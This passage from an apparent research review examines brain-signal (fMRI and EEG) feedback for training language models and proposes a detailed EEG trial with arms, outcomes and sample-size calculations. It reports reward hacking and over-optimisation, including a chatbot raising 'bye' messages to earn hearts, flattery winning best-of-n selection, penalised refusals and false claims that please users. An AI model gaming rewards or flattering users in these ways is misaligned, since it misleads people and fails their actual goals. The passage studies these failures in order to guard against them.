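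The method corrected about 80% of the models' wrong answers, again far more than random signals or random directions did. The researchers suggest that it didn't correct them all because the people saw pictures and the models read text. A shorter search may also have contributed, with at most 50 steps instead of 200 and therefore 10 checks per recording instead of 40.

This is good supporting evidence, because the people, the task and the form of the problems were all different. It also makes the button-press explanation less likely, because the researchers chose voxels that were more active during this task than during a simpler matching task that also involved button presses. That should have removed much of the activity common to any button press, although the chosen voxels could still have carried information about the person's answer.

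The averaged direction improved accuracy on new problems, and training with fMRI and labels worked better than training with labels alone. But the fine-tuning comparison was less even than in the main experiment. The researchers used the 10 people whose recordings had corrected the most errors, and applied the brain signal only to problems that the search had corrected. Four of the five models had also already been trained on labels before the combined training, and the researchers don't mention giving the label-only models an equal amount of further training.

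### Replications and later citations

No independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a paper on the role of language in AI systems and human thought, cites the study as showing that steering with brain data raises accuracy "by up to 13 points across ten models". That wording combines the 13-point gain from the best fine-tuning run of one model on one type of problem with the average gain across ten models, which was 2.2 points. The same paper concludes that brain data are a training signal "orthogonal to text", which overstates the evidence because nobody has compared the fMRI data with another language model's activations.

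Another group could run the missing controls fairly easily, because both fMRI datasets are public and Xiao and colleagues have released their code and generated problems. The group could permute the recordings, substitute response times or remove the precentral voxels without scanning anyone.

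## A trial that could settle the claim

Each published study lacks at least one of the important comparisons, but a single trial could include them all. It would use EEG, because fMRI would cost too much for the number of people needed.

### The task

Suppose participants have to write to a landlord about a broken boiler, and software privately assigns their goals. One has to get a firm repair date, another has to stay on good terms before the lease comes up for renewal, and a third has to create a written record for a later claim. The language model receives only the landlord's last message and the facts about the boiler.

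In a session of 40 tasks, 30 would have assigned goals like these. For the other ten, participants would bring short messages they need to write. The researchers would send the versions the participants approve, which would give participants a reason to judge honestly. Each task would have four steps.

1. The model writes three short samples that take different approaches. The participant reads them in an EEG cap and rates each one, while the computer records gaze, mouse movements and response times.
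2. After the recording ends, the participant answers several more questions about the samples.
3. The model writes eight new drafts. In each arm of the trial, a reward model scores the drafts using that arm's information about the participant, and the highest-scoring draft becomes the arm's final text.
4. The next day, the participant reads all eight drafts without the cap and says whether each one does what they wanted.

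Participants judge every draft without knowing which arm chose it, so they can't favour an arm. At 20 seconds a draft, the judging takes just under two hours. The researchers could later test stricter control signals, such as another person's EEG, without collecting more data.

### The arms

| Arm | What its reward model receives |
|---|---|
| Text | The task, the samples and the new drafts |
| Ratings | The text and one rating for each sample |
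| Behaviour | The text, the ratings, gaze, mouse movements and response times |
| Brain | Everything in the behaviour arm, plus the EEG |
| Shuffled brain | The same, but with EEG from a different task in the same person's session |
| Extra ratings | Everything in the behaviour arm, plus as many further answers as the recording budget would buy |

The reward models would train on tasks and kinds of goal that are not in the test. If the EEG decoder needs a calibration session with each participant, every arm would also get the ratings from that session.

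The text arm may do well even though the goals are private. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could tell an answer that met a particular user's requirements from one that ignored them. The best model was right about 76% of the time in one subject area without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal and general preferences. The preferred answers also scored slightly higher on general qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, at about 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.7 for the others. The brain arm's performance therefore means little until researchers compare it with the other arms.

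### Spending the recording budget on questions

Suppose it takes 45 minutes to fit and calibrate the cap. In that time, a participant could answer 270 ten-second questions, or nearly seven for each task. The extra-ratings arm would use these answers.

The full cost of recording would buy more answers. If participants earn $20 an hour, a technician earns $30 an hour for a two-hour session, and equipment costs $15 a session, the recording costs $90, which would pay for 1,620 answers. A wearable headset that takes five minutes to fit and costs $2 a session would add only $3.67, enough to pay for 66 answers. These prices are only illustrative, but they show how much the comparison depends on the equipment.

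The trial should therefore estimate how many answers a recording is worth. The researchers could give the extra-ratings arm one further answer per task, then two, and so on, until it performs as well as the brain arm. Developers could then use their own prices to compare recordings with extra answers, though if one answer is enough, even the cheap headset is not worth buying.

For assigned goals, the extra questions would be limited to ratings and comparisons, because a participant could reveal the whole goal in one typed sentence. For real messages, the researchers could also ask what the participant would change. A commercial product could include this question too, so the trial has to compare EEG with it. If EEG helps less than this question but more than repeated ratings, its main use would be for people who can't or won't explain what they want.

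### Outcomes

The primary outcome would be the share of tasks with held-out kinds of goal where the participant says the final text did what they wanted. The researchers would report results for real messages separately, because they can't control what kinds of goal people bring.

The first secondary outcome is calibration, measured by the log loss of each reward model's predictions. The second is honesty, measured by the number of false claims that independent checkers find using a fact sheet for each task. If the sheet says that the tenant missed two repair appointments, a letter claiming that the landlord never offered one might still serve the tenant's goal and get the tenant's approval. The primary outcome could therefore improve because the model had started making false claims.

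The third is harmful compliance, or how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. Training on users' reactions could make this worse. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them. An EEG satisfaction decoder could easily learn the same bias.

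The last is general ability, measured with standard tests before and after training, in case the model gets better at these letters but worse at everything else.

### Measuring again after optimisation

Choosing the best of eight drafts only weakly tests a reward model. Developers would want to use its scores to train a language model, which could then learn to write text that scores highly without serving anyone's goal.

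Suppose one draft in 100 contains flattery that people dislike but the decoder scores above everything else. This would hardly affect the decoder's measured accuracy. But a system that shows only its highest-scoring draft would show flattery 15% of the time if it writes 16 drafts, 47% if it writes 64, and 92% if it writes 256. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the outputs a reward model scores highest.

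According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model, either by training or by choosing the best of many outputs, can eventually lower performance as judged by a better reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with DPO, the method that Harada and Oseki used with EEG labels.

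Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write stories, using grades from a similar model as the reward. A much stronger model took the place of a human expert. The expert's grades rose at first but fell within a few hundred training steps. When they trained the grader to predict only the expert's score, without the written critique, the decline began within 200 steps, even after updates with fresh feedback. Agreement between grader and expert also fell during training. A satisfaction decoder also outputs only a score, so it may be similarly fragile, but the study had only one or two runs per method and no human judges.

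Han and colleagues' results come from real users. Across ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. When they trained a version with a high weight on this reward, hearts rose by 28%, but helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

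In that experiment, the users' reactions really did increase. A brain-trained model could also produce more of the brain activity associated with satisfaction while serving people's goals less well. Recording participants' brain activity again would not reveal this, so researchers have to ask them whether the model served their goals.

The closest evidence from brain signals is weak. When Kim and colleagues gave their EEG reward its highest weight, the simulated robot arm succeeded least often but also collided least on average. They suggest that it became too cautious. An arm that attempts little also makes few visible mistakes, so it could score well with an error decoder. But the number of collisions varied greatly, and the EEG came from people watching a different robot.

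The trial therefore needs a second stage. The researchers would train a copy of the language model against each arm's reward model, using only the training goals, and save each copy at several points during training. The participants would return for 40 new tasks and wear the cap while reading three samples for each. Each copy would receive the samples with its arm's estimates of how well they met the goal, then write a final text. The participants would judge these texts the next day, in random order and without knowing which copy wrote them.

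If performance falls during training, the researchers could collect new data and update the reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation tends to shrink over repeated rounds of this kind. Each round would require more recording for the brain arm, so the extra-ratings arm should get an equal budget for new questions.

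### How many people

Suppose the behaviour arm meets the goal on 80% of tasks and the brain arm on 82%. If different people judged each arm, the number of independent judgements needed per arm would be:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The result is 7.85 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 judgements per arm.

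The same person can judge both arms' texts on each task, which removes differences in how hard the tasks are and how strict the judges are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing language models. If ψ is the share of tasks where exactly one arm succeeds and d is the difference in success rates, the number of tasks needed is:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_\beta\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

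If ψ, the share of tasks on which exactly one arm succeeds, is 10%, the brain arm alone succeeds on 6% of tasks and the behaviour arm alone on 4%. About 2,000 tasks are then enough to detect the difference of 2 percentage points, but the number depends heavily on ψ.

| Tasks where exactly one arm succeeds | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 980 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 30.8% | 6,040 |

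In the last row, the two arms succeed independently, so pairing doesn't reduce the required sample size. The researchers could measure ψ partway through the trial and adjust the sample size without looking at which arm is ahead. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes this approach for medical tests.

Judgements from one person are not independent. If ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, and each person completes m trials, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

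$$DE = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Zhang and colleagues recorded 130 trials from each of ten people. If the intraclass correlation (ρ) is assumed to be 0.05, the design effect is 7.45, so the 1,300 trials provide only as much information as about 175 independent ones for estimating a population average. More trials from the same ten people could never raise this above 10/0.05, or 200. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the same trials would be equivalent to about 49 independent ones.

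For a paired comparison, ρ describes how much the benefit varies between people, not how strict they are. With ψ at 10%, a ρ of 0.05 means the true benefit has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points across people. This spread is large compared with an average gain of two points, so 0.05 is a cautious assumption.

The brain arm has to beat both the behaviour arm and the shuffled-brain arm. To have at least an 80% chance of detecting both differences, the researchers need a 90% chance of detecting each, which takes about 2,620 independent tasks. Only each person's 30 tasks with assigned goals count towards the primary outcome. The design effect is then 2.45, so the trial needs 2,620 × 2.45 / 30, or about 214 people. Recruiting 220 would leave a small margin. If the brain arm had no advantage, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.2 points either side of the estimate,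 which would usually be enough to rule out a two-point gain.

In the second stage, the copies write different texts, so one arm will probably succeed where the other fails on more of the tasks. If this happens on 20% of tasks, 220 people are enough to detect a gain of three percentage points but not two.

Researchers often overlook this clustering. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot but treated every prompt as independent. For a version with a lower weight on the reward, they reported a 9.7% rise in hearts (p = 0.034). If users sent an average of five prompts each and ρ were 0.05, the p-value would rise to about 0.053. The 28% rise would remain clearly significant after such a correction. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its planned sample size treated repeated runs of the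 same task as independent, but the design effects turned out to be between 2.4 and 12.4.

The software should also draw each person's tasks from a pool of several hundred, because if all 220 people did the same 30 tasks with assigned goals, the result might depend on a few unusual tasks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a model for comparing more than two systems that treats the questions as a random sample. The researchers could extend it to treat the participants as a random sample too.

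### Rules to fix in advance

The researchers should preregister the trial by publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. In the plan, they should name the two main comparisons, set the smallest gain worth having at two points (three after optimisation), and state which faulty recordings they will exclude. They should keep tasks where a participant's answers are inconsistent. They should correct the remaining comparisons between arms for the number of tests. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every pair of systems, so researchers can't count only the comparisons they like.

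Every arm should get the same tuning budget, such as 50 combinations of settings tried on people who are not in the test. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good example to follow for the second stage. It compares reward models by training language models from the same starting point, with the same prompts, settings and amount of generated text, then uses separate evaluators to judge the results. The researchers should also train several copies per arm from different random seeds, because Ye and Benton saw large differences between runs on the same data.

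The researchers should report each person's results, mainly to check whether a few people account for the whole gain. One session isn't enough to tell who benefits. Over 30 tasks, the two arms would have different outcomes on only about three. Even if the brain arm won all three, an exact test would give p = 0.25. The less conservative mid-p version, which *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends over the exact test, would give 0.125. Inviting ten of the participants back for ten sessions each would show much more clearly how the benefit varies.

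A second laboratory should then repeat the trial with its own participants and EEG equipment, using the first laboratory's analysis code. It should test both the original decoder, unchanged, and one retrained on its own recordings. If only the retrained decoder works, the effect is probably real, but each new site would have to collect recordings to retrain the decoder.

### Testing on a strong model

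Some small models often fail to act on what people want, which leaves more room for an extra signal to help. In Kwon's steering experiments, which used no brain data, three models with eight billion parameters or fewer respected a person's wish for recognition 57% to 65% of the time by default, and steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. Three others, including the largest of the six, already did so 82% to 93% of the time, and steering made no clear difference.

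The trial should therefore use one of the strongest models available. The first stage uses only the model's drafts, so its weights can be private. The second stage requires a strong model that the researchers can train, such as one with public weights. Running the first stage on a small model as well would show whether EEG becomes less useful as models improve.

### Reading the results

Some of the most informative results are mixed. If the brain and shuffled-brain arms beat the behaviour arm by the same amount, the extra training data helped but the match between recording and task did not. If the brain arm leads before optimisation but not afterwards, the EEG contains useful information but makes a poor training target. Developers could still use the EEG to choose between drafts.

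In the table, a gain counts as too small if its whole 95% confidence interval lies below the preregistered minimum. A non-significant result whose interval reaches that minimum does not settle the claim. Because the trial tests EEG in people who can answer questions, a refutation would not rule out other instruments, or uses for people who can't speak or type.

| Claim | Supported if | Refuted if |
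|---|---|---|
| Decoding | EEG alone predicts which samples meet the goal better than shuffled EEG does | Any advantage over shuffled EEG is too small |
| Incremental value | The brain arm has a lower log loss than both the behaviour and shuffled-brain arms | The improvement over either arm is too small |
| Task gain | Before optimisation, the brain arm meets more goals than the behaviour arm, even if the shuffled-brain arm does too | The gain over the behaviour arm is too small |
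| Alignment gain | After optimisation, the brain arm meets more held-out goals than the behaviour and shuffled-brain arms, without more false claims or harmful compliance | The gain over either arm is too small, or it comes with more false claims or harmful compliance |
| Value for money | The brain arm meets more held-out goals than the extra-ratings arm at equal cost | The extra-ratings arm does at least as well at equal or lower cost |
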